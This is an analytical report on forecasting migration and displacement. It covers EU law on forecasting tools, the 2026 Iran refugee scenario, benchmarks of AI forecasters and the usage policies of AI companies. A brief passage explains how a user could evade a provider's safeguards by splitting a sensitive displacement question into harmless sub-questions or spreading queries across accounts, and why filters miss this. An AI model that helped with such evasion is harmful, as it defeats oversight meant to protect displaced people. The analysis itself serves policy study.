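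Most of the remaining alternatives belonged to governments. Merging with one of these would have let in users the consortium had promised to exclude, so the consortium put the tool on hold, as Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos explain. It kept the purpose rule, but aid groups lost the prospect of using a tool they had spent three years helping to design. Such a rule needs funding that does not depend on the people it excludes.

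### The CLANDESTINO database

Between 2007 and 2009 an earlier EU-funded project, CLANDESTINO, collected estimates of how many people were living in 12 EU countries without permission. It published them without restrictions in its *Database on Irregular Migration*, with notes on their quality. ELIAMEP, a Greek research foundation, coordinated the project. The researchers wanted to expose what ELIAMEP's *Reliability instead of 'number games'* calls the deliberate use of unjustified numbers to dramatise irregular migration.

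People who publish data have little control over whether its users also accept their conclusions. Akkerman reports that Frontex used the database in its annual risk analyses between 2010 and 2014. The researchers had concluded from falling numbers that hasty emergency measures and bigger budgets for border control were unnecessary, but Akkerman argues that later EU policy completely disregarded this conclusion.

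The case is a limited precedent. The database contained estimates of people already in Europe, not forecasts of arrivals. It is also unclear whether Frontex repurposed the estimates, because CLANDESTINO's *Size of Irregular Migration* (2009) names law enforcement among the fields that needed better estimates, alongside migrants' rights and programmes to give people legal status. Frontex used the figures, but Akkerman does not identify a patrol, fence or expulsion that depended on them, so the case does not document coercive use.

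PICUM, a network that defends the rights of undocumented migrants, was a partner in CLANDESTINO. Thirteen years after that project ended, PICUM signed the letter against the EUMigraTool.

### Whether inaccurate forecasts can be dangerous

Migration forecasts may do harm even though they are inaccurate. Angenendt and colleagues found that no existing technology could predict arrivals months in advance as precisely as European politicians wanted. The models mostly extend past trends, so they cannot predict events such as the fall of Kabul or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2022, staff at the EU's asylum agency considered their own model too unreliable to share its forecasts even with the Commission.

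This argument is a good reason to worry less about one kind of danger. The EUMigraTool forecast asylum applications for whole countries, so even a perfect figure for Italy would not have helped a patrol boat crew decide where to look. But the argument also weakens the case for building the tool, because an aid group that trusts a bad forecast may prepare for the wrong people. The model also performed best for the largest flows of applicants, which interest border agencies most.

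A forecast can also serve a political purpose without being accurate. Suppose a model predicts between 400 and 1,600 arrivals next month. A minister who already wants more border guards can announce that "up to 1,600" people are coming and leave out the lower figure. Angenendt and colleagues warn that simplified presentations like this hide uncertainty. They observe, as Angenendt and Koch do a year later, that such figures are often used to defend decisions already made. They add that Frontex uses its information on irregular migration to win support for its own expansion.

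They base this on published research and on conversations with 26 people from ministries, EU bodies, research groups and aid organisations. They do not trace a particular border measure to a forecast, so their evidence is stronger for a general pattern than for any single case. ICMPD's *Tread lightly* (2024) describes a similar pattern in the use of existing data. A successor to CLANDESTINO found no definite change in the number of irregular migrants since 2008, although people in political debates often suggest that it keeps rising.

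But if a minister can justify a decision with almost any number, keeping the EUMigraTool's forecasts secret would still leave plenty of others to quote. The access rule also made it harder for critics to challenge the minister's figure, because outsiders could read about the method and the test results but could not compare the monthly forecasts with what happened.

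## EU law on migration forecasts and the 2026 Iran war

The groups that opposed the EUMigraTool in 2022 hoped that the EU's AI Act would ban predictive systems that help authorities stop people at borders. The Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, contains no such ban and does not list systems that forecast migration flows as high-risk. Another set of EU laws, the Pact on Migration and Asylum, makes yearly forecasts an official factor in how much help member states must give each other. The Pact began to apply in June 2026, three and a half months after the start of a war in Iran that raised fears of a very large refugee movement.

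### From a proposed ban to no listing

Campaigners and the European Parliament asked for different things. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, formed in February 2023 with members including Access Now and PICUM, wanted to ban authorities from using predictive analytics for pushbacks, in which border guards force people back without considering their asylum claims. Such a ban would depend on how authorities use a forecast, so officials could still have predicted arrivals to plan how many beds they needed.

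In June 2023, Parliament voted for a milder measure, which would have expanded the high-risk list to include AI systems that migration authorities use to forecast migration and border crossings. The measure would have applied whether officials used the forecasts to plan beds or patrols, but they could have kept using the systems under certain conditions.

Neither proposal survived the negotiations with national governments. The final Act, which Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024, lists four high-risk uses of AI in migration: lie detectors and similar tools, assessments of the risk a person poses, help with examining asylum, visa and residence applications, and systems that detect or identify people. EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, the coalition's statement on the vote, complains that the list leaves out "forecasting tools used to predict, interdict and curtail migration". The statement blames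 member states, police and the security industry for the Act's wider exemptions for police and migration authorities, but does not say who removed forecasting tools or why.

The coalition also complained that the list excluded biometric identification systems. The Commission has since read the list more broadly, and counts live facial recognition at border crossings as high-risk. But it interprets the list's coverage of forecasts much as the coalition did.

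### The Commission's draft guidance

The European Commission set out its reading of the Act on 19 May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The draft is for consultation, and there is no known final version. Even a final version would not bind the courts, because the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

The draft discusses forecasts under point 7(b) of the Act's Annex III, which concerns the risk "posed by a natural person" (a human being, not a company) who enters or wants to enter the EU. The point covers systems meant to give individuals a score, category or flag that can influence decisions on their entry, stay, detention or return. The European Commission's web page *Migration, asylum and border control management*, which gives the same examples, excludes from this point a system meant to "detect trends and patterns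 in migration, anticipate flows", provided "no natural persons are identified or identifiable from the aggregated data".

The table compares this example with others from the guidance.

| What the AI system does | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts migration flows in aggregate | No | Nobody is identifiable |
| Flags an incoming group as a health risk, so that everyone on a flight is tested | No | The whole group gets the same treatment |
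| Applies overstay rates for a route to named travellers | Yes | It flags individuals |
| Calculates overstay rates, which a separate set of rules applies to named travellers | Yes, in combination | Together the modules flag individuals |
| Detects people approaching a land border and alerts patrols | Yes | It detects people for border control |
| Detects people in distress at sea, only for rescue | No | Its sole purpose is to save lives |

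In the fourth example, a forecast about a group becomes part of a high-risk system. Suppose an AI system calculates that 12% of summer visitors on a certain route overstay their visas, compared with 3% of all visitors. A simple program, which need not use AI, then selects named travellers on that route for a second check. Neither part is high-risk alone, but the European Commission treats them as one high-risk system if their joint purpose is to assess individuals. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the rules by splitting a product in two. The same principle applies to AI agents that work together.

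The guidance is less clear about what happens when a person links a system's output to individuals. A system that finds patterns of document fraud is outside the rules, but comes within them if someone later applies the patterns to named individuals to decide whom to check. Yet a system that flags vehicles for technical inspection stays outside the rules even if guards routinely check the passengers too. A forecast that leads a commander to stop everyone on a certain road would probably also stay outside, because it does not score individuals.

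A system that aggregates its data can still fall under the rules. According to the draft, combined statistics can be personal data if the groups are very small or someone can link the statistics to other records. A forecast that four people from one village will reach a certain crossing on Tuesday might identify them to anyone who knows the village. A forecast that 4,000 people will reach it might be more useful to a border force, but would not identify anyone.

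The high-risk duties for migration systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed the original date of 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems that public authorities already use may have longer to comply. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Under the draft guidance, these dates matter for a forecast of total arrivals only if it becomes part of a system that assesses individuals.

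### Protecting individuals and protecting groups

There are good reasons to focus on individuals. A wrong risk score can lead to someone's detention or deportation, and that person needs a way to challenge the score. The Commission also wants to keep the list narrow to avoid unnecessary burdens on most AI systems. If every migration forecast were high-risk, a ministry would face the same kind of paperwork for predicting how many interpreters it needed as for scoring visa applicants. Refugee law also directly protects people from what authorities might do with a forecast, and the draft notes that any use of AI must respect access to asylum and the ban on returning people to persecution.

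But rules on individual risk do little to prevent the group harm that the EDPS saw in EASO's reports on refugees' routes. The health example shows this most clearly. The draft places the system outside point 7(b) partly because everyone receives the same treatment. Testing a whole flight for an infectious disease may be reasonable, and even fairer than singling people out, but closing a border to everyone is also equal treatment and could send all of them back to danger.

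The line between detection and prediction is also hard to justify by the harm each can do. A camera system that detects 50 people approaching a border and alerts a patrol is high-risk, but a model that forecasts for the same patrol, a week earlier, where thousands will arrive is not. The camera affects particular people more directly, and its mistakes may leave them little time to object. But the forecast gives the border force much more time to prepare and could affect far more people.

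Adding forecasts to the high-risk list would have had limited benefits. The Commission says the duties are meant to ensure that systems "perform accurately and as intended" and that someone assesses and reduces the risks to people's rights. But authorities could use a more accurate forecast to send soldiers to a crossing just as easily as to send tents. The public might not have learned much either, because, as the coalition pointed out, the Act exempts migration authorities from registering their high-risk systems in the public database.

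The most useful addition would probably have been the impact assessment that the Act requires of public bodies before they use most high-risk systems. The assessment must cover the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. Officials planning to use a forecast would have had to write down what it could mean for Afghans or Eritreans as a group, although they could still have gone ahead.

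The Commission can still add forecasts to the list through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, if it finds that they pose a risk at least as great as the systems already on it. In assessing that risk, it must consider whether a system could disproportionately affect a particular group, so critics can make their argument under the existing law. Their argument would be much stronger if a forecast were documented to have led to pushbacks, but no migration forecast in Europe has yet been tied to any.

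### Yearly projections under the Pact

The Pact on Migration and Asylum has applied since 12 June 2026. It requires the European Commission to publish a yearly report on the previous 12 months, with a projection for the coming year. The first, the *European Annual Asylum and Migration Report (2025)*, describes itself as an "early warning and awareness tool", but it is also part of a procedure for sharing responsibility between states.

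The Commission decides which countries are under migratory pressure, which are at risk of it, and which face a significant migratory situation. It then proposes how much help the countries under pressure should receive, taking the projection into account. Governments negotiate the total and pledge contributions, and the Council, where national ministers meet, adopts the result as the Annual Solidarity Pool. Countries under pressure can draw on the pool and do not have to carry out their own pledges.

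In November 2025 the Commission found Greece, Cyprus, Spain and Italy to be under pressure, according to EMN Belgium's *European Commission launches first Annual Migration Management Cycle*. Illegal arrivals were projected to fall further in 2026. Agence Europe's *Pact on Migration and Asylum* gives the Pact's yearly commitment as at least 30,000 relocations or €600 million, which is €20,000 per person. A country whose fair share was 5% would take in 1,500 people or pay €30 million. If governments raised the total to 40,000 because of a higher projection, the same country would take in 2,000 people or pay €40 million.

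The projection is one of several inputs to a political negotiation, whereas the trigger in an anticipatory action framework releases help automatically. The Commission kept its provisional figures for the first pool confidential. That may help governments bargain, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see how much the projection influenced the proposal.

Governments also have a stake in the projections, as they do in the IPC's hunger classifications, because a higher projection benefits countries that expect help and disadvantages those that expect to pay. There is no known evidence that any government has distorted the Pact's projections. The Commission consulted member states when developing its method for judging pressure and published the method, which should make gross distortion easier to notice.

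The pool can support both protective and coercive measures. Relocation moves asylum seekers from an overcrowded system to a country with more room. Governments can also contribute border equipment, or money for projects outside the EU "to reduce irregular arrivals and increase returns". The Pact does not limit the projection to either purpose, so the same projection of more arrivals could help to justify new reception centres in Greece or more patrols in a transit country.

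A yearly cycle also has trouble with sudden crises. The Commission published the first projection on 11 November 2025, using an analysis of the period up to June, so the projection could not account for a war that began at the end of February 2026. In the first half of 2026, EU countries, Norway and Switzerland received about 332,000 asylum applications, 17% fewer than a year earlier, according to the EUAA. This is consistent with the projected fall, but the projection concerned illegal arrivals, and many asylum applicants arrive legally.

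Future projections may be harder to check just as they gain legal importance. The EUAA is redesigning its main data system to match the Pact's new procedures, and warns that this may make some figures less comparable over time. Forecasters who train models on the old figures will have to work out whether a change in the data reflects people's movements or a new way of counting them.

### The 10% scenario

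The EUAA's *Latest Asylum Trends 2025* (2026) describes Iran as a potential flashpoint. Iranians made only about 8,000 asylum applications in Europe in 2025, which put them 31st among nationalities. But Iran has about 90 million people, and according to the report, the displacement of 10% of them "would rival the largest refugee flows of recent decades". The agency calls this scenario "highly speculative" and notes that it depends on people using Turkey as a transit country.

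The agency finished the text in February and published it in early March, a few days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Readers could easily have mistaken the passage for a forecast of the war's effects. Politis' *EU Asylum Agency Warns of Potential Refugee Influx from Iran* explains that the agency drafted the report before the war, but its headline still presents the scenario as a warning. The agency was more careful once the war had begun, saying that "it would be irresponsible to make any hypothetical or predictive statement", The New Arab reported.

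Ten per cent of 90 million is 9 million people, compared with the about 8 million who have left Venezuela since 2013. The agency's 10% figure is not a forecast, because the agency gave no probability or time period. It also did not explain why it had chosen 10% rather than 2% or 20%. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the figure, and it is not wrong just because 9 million people did not leave.

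The passage also treats displacement and refugee flows as the same. Most displaced people stay in their own country, so 9 million displaced Iranians could mean far fewer refugees. McNeil and Yedikardes (2026) reported in *More than 3 million Iranians have been displaced so far* that UNHCR estimated 3.2 million displaced people in Iran by mid-March, more than a third of the scenario's 9 million. Yet only about 1,300 Iranians a day were fleeing through Turkey. At that rate, 9 million people would take 19 years to leave through Turkey, even if nobody returned.

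The EUAA was more cautious in a later analysis. It noted that asylum applications by Iranians had risen gradually after the crackdowns of 2022 and 2023 and had stayed low compared with other crises. But it warned that even a relatively small share of Iran's 90 million people could file many applications in a short time.

Listing forecasting tools as high-risk would not have affected the 10% figure, because anyone can calculate it from a population total without an AI system. A number that simple can still influence a political debate, particularly when an official agency publishes it and newspapers repeat it in the first days of a war.

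### Preparations in Turkey and the EU

Turkey had begun to strengthen its border with Iran before the agency published its scenario in March, so the scenario cannot have caused this work. In January Turkey's defence ministry announced that it had added 380 kilometres of concrete wall, 203 optical towers and 43 observation posts along the border. Turkey could have had its own forecasts, but there is no known evidence that one led to the wall. It also had other reasons to build, since it had already taken in millions of Syrians and public opinion had turned against them.

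After the war began, the Turkish interior minister described plans to house Iranians either in "buffer zones" at the border or in camps and other temporary accommodation in Turkey. McNeil and Yedikardes took this from the newspaper Hürriyet and do not mention the EUAA's scenario as a reason for the plans. The war itself is a more obvious reason. The plans became public after the agency's report, but this does not show whether Turkish officials had read it.

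The plans could be used to protect people or to coerce them. Tents and food near the border would help people who had just escaped the bombing, but a buffer zone could also stop them from travelling further or applying for asylum. Riccardo Gasco, an analyst at the IstanPol Institute, predicted that Turkey would send troops to control the border while asking the EU for money to help refugees.

Turkey also had a reason to emphasise the danger of large numbers of people leaving Iran. Under a 2016 deal, the EU offered it up to €6 billion for Syrian refugees, and in return Turkey was to stop people setting out for Greece. The deal was due for renewal in 2026, and the prospect of millions of Iranians arriving could strengthen Turkey's position in the talks even if few came. However, there is no known evidence that Turkish negotiators used the 10% figure.

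The EU's own preparations are harder to assess. Politis wrote that the EU was stepping up its preparedness, and McNeil and Yedikardes reported that European governments were making contingency plans, but neither account links a specific measure to the scenario. Contingency plans can include reception places, money for Iran's neighbours or tighter border controls, so the existence of a plan does not show whether it would protect displaced people.

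### Where people went

The war displaced many people, but few Iranians went to Europe. They made about 800 asylum applications there in March, according to the EUAA, compared with an average of about 670 a month in 2025. The agency did not consider this a notable increase. Its review of the first half of the year found that the fighting in Iran and Lebanon had not led to more applications in Europe.

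By early July, UNHCR reported that most people who had moved within Iran had gone home. In August, IOM found that movements in the country were local and temporary, although thousands of people could not return because the war had damaged their homes.

The largest recorded movement across Iran's borders went east:

| Movement | Period in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| From Iran to Afghanistan | 1 March to 10 August | About 662,000 crossings |
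| From Afghanistan to Iran | Same period | About 305,000 crossings |
| From Iran to Pakistan | To 9 August | About 38,000 crossings |
| Afghans returning from Iran | Start of the war to 4 July | About 269,000 people |

The first three rows count crossings, so one trader or worker may be counted several times. Many people crossed for work, business or family visits rather than to flee. The last row is the clearest evidence of harm, because about 210,000 of those returns (about 79%) were deportations. The EUAA regards the returns as a secondary effect of the war. But Iran was already expelling more Afghans in 2025, so some of these deportations would probably have happened anyway.

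The scenario highlighted Iranians who might travel west through Turkey. It left out how a crisis could affect Afghans living in Iran, even though the same report noted that Iran had recently been the world's second-largest host of refugees. A forecast of deportations to Afghanistan would have been much more useful to aid planners than an estimate of how many Iranians might reach Europe.

The low numbers in Europe do not prove that Turkey's wall worked. IOM's head in Iran said in March that people were staying mainly to be with their families and protect their property, and because travel was dangerous and difficult. President Trump had also warned Iranians not to leave their homes while bombs were falling. On some days more people entered Iran from Turkey than left, which suggests that the wall was not the main reason so few came out. The wall may still have stopped some people, but the figures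 do not include those who never reached a crossing.

The numbers are also not evidence that few people needed protection. The EUAA acknowledges that the wider fall in applications may be partly due to tighter borders rather than less displacement. Aid agencies had little money to help the people who did move. By the end of June, UNHCR had received only 17% of the funding it needed for its work in Iran and 28% for Afghanistan.

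## AI systems that forecast on request

The EU asylum agency gave no probability for its 10% scenario for Iran. Anyone who wanted one could have asked an AI forecaster, a general-purpose AI system that gives probabilities for future events on request. UNHCR and the Danish Refugee Council spent years building models for particular regions, but a user can ask an AI forecaster about any place.

Companies such as Cassi AI, Mantic and Preseen build specialised forecasting systems around language models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) estimates that ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems.

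### From a question to a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how Cassi's system works. The system writes sub-questions and search queries, collects recent material, and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability.

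Suppose an aid agency asks whether more than 50,000 people will flee their homes in a region between January and March. The system might split this into two smaller questions: whether a local ceasefire will hold, and how many people are likely to flee in either case. It would then search for news of the ceasefire, aid agencies' reports, food prices and perhaps the latest VIEWS forecast.

Next it needs a base rate, which is how often such a thing has happened before. If more than 50,000 people fled in 6 of the past 40 quarters, the base rate is 15%. The system adjusts this for current conditions. If it gives the ceasefire a 30% chance of collapsing, and puts the chance of such a large displacement at 60% after a collapse and 10% otherwise, the result is:

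0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

The system repeats the process several times, often with different models. If five attempts give 18%, 22%, 25%, 31% and 40%, it might report the median, 25%. Combining estimates cancels out some random errors, but it does not help if all five attempts relied on the same mistaken news report.

According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), current evidence does not establish that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised statistical models. Language models are most useful for evidence that past figures do not yet reflect. In this example, a statistical model could project the monthly counts, and a language model could process reports about the ceasefire.

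### Comparisons with the public and with experts

AI systems overtook the general public at forecasting while still trailing experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from around autumn 2025, reported that the median public forecast had fallen from second to 22nd place in a year on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasters. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, still led with a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best AI model (lower is better).

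By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices and ACLED's conflict records, and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system was the first to rank above superforecasters on the market questions, which often concern one-off events.

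There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it estimates how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) argued in April that data questions favour AI, and noted that superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions while the nearest AI scored 75.8. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts. Cassi's July result has since answered part of its criticism.

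Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, so a system could do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August, 442 had scored worse than the price they were shown and none had demonstrably beaten it.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by hiding its professional forecasters' predictions from the bots that compete with them. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professionals answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to car deliveries. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

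Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average scores of a team of the best bots:

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

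A score of −0.26 is roughly what the bots would get if they gave a 59.8% chance to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 60%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots made the team worse. All 274 together scored −12.08, so combining estimates works best when most of them are good.

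Bots have also done well against the wider public. On 20 August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with Preseen, but the leaderboard is public. Together, these results put the best AI systems at about the level of top human forecasters on ordinary tournament questions.

Conditional questions are harder. A relief planner might ask how many people would use one border crossing if the authorities closed another. In November 2026, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. Alexander reports that when the institute tested them about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

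### Tests on conflict, hunger and displacement

Success in general forecasting tournaments does not show that an AI system can predict displacement from a district that few journalists visit. ForecastBench includes questions based on ACLED's data, but the institute's July announcement gives no separate score for those questions.

The largest test on conflict used models that are now old. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether deaths in 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level within 30 days. Nemkova scored 660 cases by the F1 measure:

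F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of predicted escalations that happened, and R is the share of actual escalations that the forecaster predicted. Deaths rose enough to count as an escalation in 132 of the 660 cases, so a forecaster who predicted an escalation every time would have a P of 0.2, an R of 1 and an F1 of 0.333. GPT-4o also scored 0.333, and Llama scored 0.374. A simple regression that used recent violence but not the country's identity scored 0.402.

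Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage for their level of conflict. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed the five that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types instead of forecasting changes within them.

The comparison was uneven, however, because the models received only a country's name and a date, while the regression received figures on recent deaths and incidents. When Nemkova gave the models three months of incident counts, their scores fell to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. But the question was about deaths, which do not always rise and fall with the number of incidents. Unlike current AI forecasters, the models also could not search the news, so the test is weak evidence of how well current forecasters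 would perform.

Uneven news coverage could still be a problem for newer systems. Nemkova found 0.29 English-language articles per recorded conflict event in Myanmar and 63.9 in Israel. A system that searches the news therefore has much less information about each event in Myanmar, and a better model would not fully make up for that.

An older test is consistent with this. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) had GPT-4 estimate deaths a month ahead in five countries, first from its training data alone and then with retrieved information. Retrieval cut its average error from 218 deaths to 94 in Israel and from 176 to 97 in Iran, but made no difference in Ethiopia and slightly increased the error in Sudan and Somalia. Five countries are too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-4 is far behind current models.

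There is no known published test of a general AI forecaster on hunger or displacement, so nobody can say how well such a system would answer the aid agency's question about 50,000 people.

### What changes when anyone can ask

An agency that keeps its forecast private no longer has the only one, because outsiders have begun to publish their own, even without general AI forecasters. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes a system from a Norwegian company, Northflow Technologies, that gives weekly probabilities of Crisis, Emergency and Famine in 43 countries 90 days ahead. Anyone can read its forecasts, but Pedersen had checked the system against only four past crises, and he does not present that check as evidence of real forecasting skill.

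Users can also choose how detailed a forecast is. The Danish Refugee Council decided not to forecast where displaced people would go, but anyone can ask an AI forecaster to predict this by town, week or ethnic group. The answer may be little better than a guess, but a commander who trusted it could still send soldiers to the wrong village.

A user can also break a sensitive question into several harmless ones. Relief planners routinely ask which roads flood, which markets are open, where a community has relatives and whether fighting is likely to spread, but the answers together may suggest where people will flee. A company's safeguards may miss what the user is trying to find out if they check only one question at a time.

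Alexander notes that hiring superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, which used to limit this kind of questioning. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions would take 1,024 forecasts, which is impractical for people but would only somewhat increase the cost of using an AI system. With such forecasts, an aid agency could compare many possible emergencies, and a border force could compare the effects of closing different roads.

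### Added capability

Whether withholding a forecast protects anyone depends on its added capability, meaning how much a particular user gains from it beyond their other sources. If an agency's private forecast gives a 70% chance that people will flee and an army can get 68% from an AI system, keeping the forecast private denies the army almost nothing. But it could deprive a local charity without analysts or reliable internet of its only warning.

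A forecast's accuracy alone does not determine its added capability. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show that a less accurate forecast can improve a better one. They combine the two as follows:

*h* = *g* + λ(*f* − *g*)

Here *g* is the existing forecast, *f* is the AI forecast, and λ is the weight on the difference between them. Suppose *g* is always 50%. The AI system forecasts 80% in half of all months and 20% in the rest, but people flee in 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. The AI system is overconfident, so its average Brier score is 0.28, worse than the existing forecast's 0.25. But it correctly identifies which months are more dangerous, so combining the two forecasts with λ at one third gives 60% and 40%, and the score improves to 0.24.

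Tiwari and colleagues found the same effect on 4,974 real questions. The best language model on its own had a Brier score about 25% worse than the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. Combining the language models' forecasts with the existing ones still improved the score by 3.35%. The improvement was larger where few people had taken part in the market or crowd. It was only about half as large when the models were given the existing forecast before answering.

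This suggests that AI could improve forecasts for remote districts, where no prediction market exists, more than forecasts of a US election. But the models will add little if they can find no evidence about the district. Before deciding whether to publish a forecast, an agency could put the same question to several AI forecasters. If their answers were close to its own and proved about as accurate over time, keeping its forecasts secret would achieve little.

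The result would still differ between users, since a government with local informers has less to learn from a forecast than a militia from another region. A forecast also adds less capability as public AI systems improve, so one worth restricting in 2024 may no longer be.

### Company rules on surveillance and migration

Unlike publishers of open datasets, AI companies can refuse some requests and close accounts. However, their written rules mainly protect identifiable individuals.

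Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. It prohibits using Anthropic's products to "Target or track a person or their property without that person’s consent", and gives predictive policing and battlefield management as examples. But the same section allows "aggregated or anonymized analysis" unless the user puts it to a prohibited use.

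A forecast that 4,000 people will reach a border crossing gives a total and does not identify anyone, so whether Anthropic allows it depends on what the user plans to do with it. The section of its rules on surveillance does not mention borders or migration, but Anthropic's bans on discrimination by national origin and on law enforcement uses that violate human rights could apply. An official who used a forecast to turn back only Afghans might break both.

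OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and list migration as one of those areas. An official who read a forecast and then ordered soldiers to close a crossing would satisfy that rule, because a person made the decision. The policies also prohibit use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". This second rule could cover a border police force, but perhaps not a ministry that said it was planning reception centres.

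OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* rule out support for systems that automatically make decisions with direct consequences for "an identifiable person's rights, liberty, safety". They also rule out support for mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI defines as a government's surveillance of its own population or others within its jurisdiction. That definition doesn't cover refugees waiting on the far side of a border. The strongest protection for them is OpenAI's refusal to facilitate war crimes and gross violations of human rights. This should exclude using forecasts to starve a besieged town, but it is less clear whether it excludes using them to close a border.

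Companies can also check who their customers are. Anthropic lets approved users apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI approves exceptions for particular partners and uses. They could introduce similar checks for detailed displacement forecasts. As with the EUMigraTool, these checks would not stop an approved user from sharing a forecast with others.

Monitoring can catch some users whom identity checks miss. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That total covers many kinds of violation and does not show how many users had asked about migration or conflict.

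Monitoring questions about displacement would be particularly difficult because shelter managers and border commanders may ask the same ones. Suppose 10,000 customers ask about displacement and ten of them intend coercive use. A filter that caught nine of the ten but wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag about 500 innocent customers, many of them probably aid workers. Someone would have to investigate everyone flagged. A determined user could also spread questions across several accounts or companies.

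Anthropic's published rules may not be the ones that apply to governments, because the company can agree contracts that tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it considers the safeguards adequate. But Gizmodo relayed a report that US law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the published rules, which suggests the rules have had some effect.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

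In early 2026 Anthropic refused to exempt the US defence department from its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By 27 February the department had designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The designation, which can restrict federal contracting with a company, was still in place on 1 May.

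In a statement quoted by Techyes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that AI could combine "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life. This resembles the concern about combining harmless questions, but Amodei was writing about individuals, not the movements of groups.

OpenAI did reach an agreement with the department, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Military Will Not Use Tech for Surveillance or Weaponry* reported. OpenAI publicly listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. It argued that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI later confirmed that its national security principles also apply to this contract.

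The two companies set similar-sounding limits, but the legal basis for them seems to differ. According to Techyes, Anthropic wanted a contract that specifically banned mass domestic surveillance, while OpenAI appeared to rely heavily on existing law, including the Fourth Amendment and the rules on foreign intelligence. A promise to obey the law matters if a government might break the law, but it adds little protection against surveillance that is already legal.

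The dispute shows that a company can refuse a powerful government, but that the government can penalise the company and buy from a competitor. One company's limits therefore hold only while the customer needs that company, or while its competitors insist on similar terms. But the department accepted some limits in its agreement with OpenAI, so governments do not necessarily reject all such limits.

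The disagreement was over what the contract should allow, so it did not test whether a company could detect a breach. Detecting one may be hard in classified work. OpenAI acknowledges that in some highly sensitive settings "our visibility may appropriately be limited", and expects government oversight bodies to do much of the checking. The disputed limits also would not have protected displaced people in another country from a forecast of where they would gather, because such a forecast is neither domestic surveillance nor an autonomous weapon.

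### Open-weight models

Companies can monitor questions and close accounts only when their models run on computers they control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. The developer cannot see what those users ask or take back their copies. An army could use such a model to forecast displacement without any AI company knowing.

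Open-weight models are generally somewhat behind the best closed ones. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on mathematics, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap was about four months across general benchmarks in May 2026. The gap was much wider in the project's own October test, where a system using the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none of ten research problems and the best closed system solved nine.

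The gap between open-weight and closed models may be smaller in forecasting. In spring 2026 Metaculus gave 65 bots the same instructions and compared the models behind them. The open-weight model DeepSeek 3.2 came fifth with an average score of 7.2, compared with 11.3 for the winner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the margins of error overlapped. The four models that Tiwari and colleagues used to improve existing forecasts were also open-weight. If open-weight models are only months behind, a company whose closed model refuses a government's questions will delay that government by about that long.

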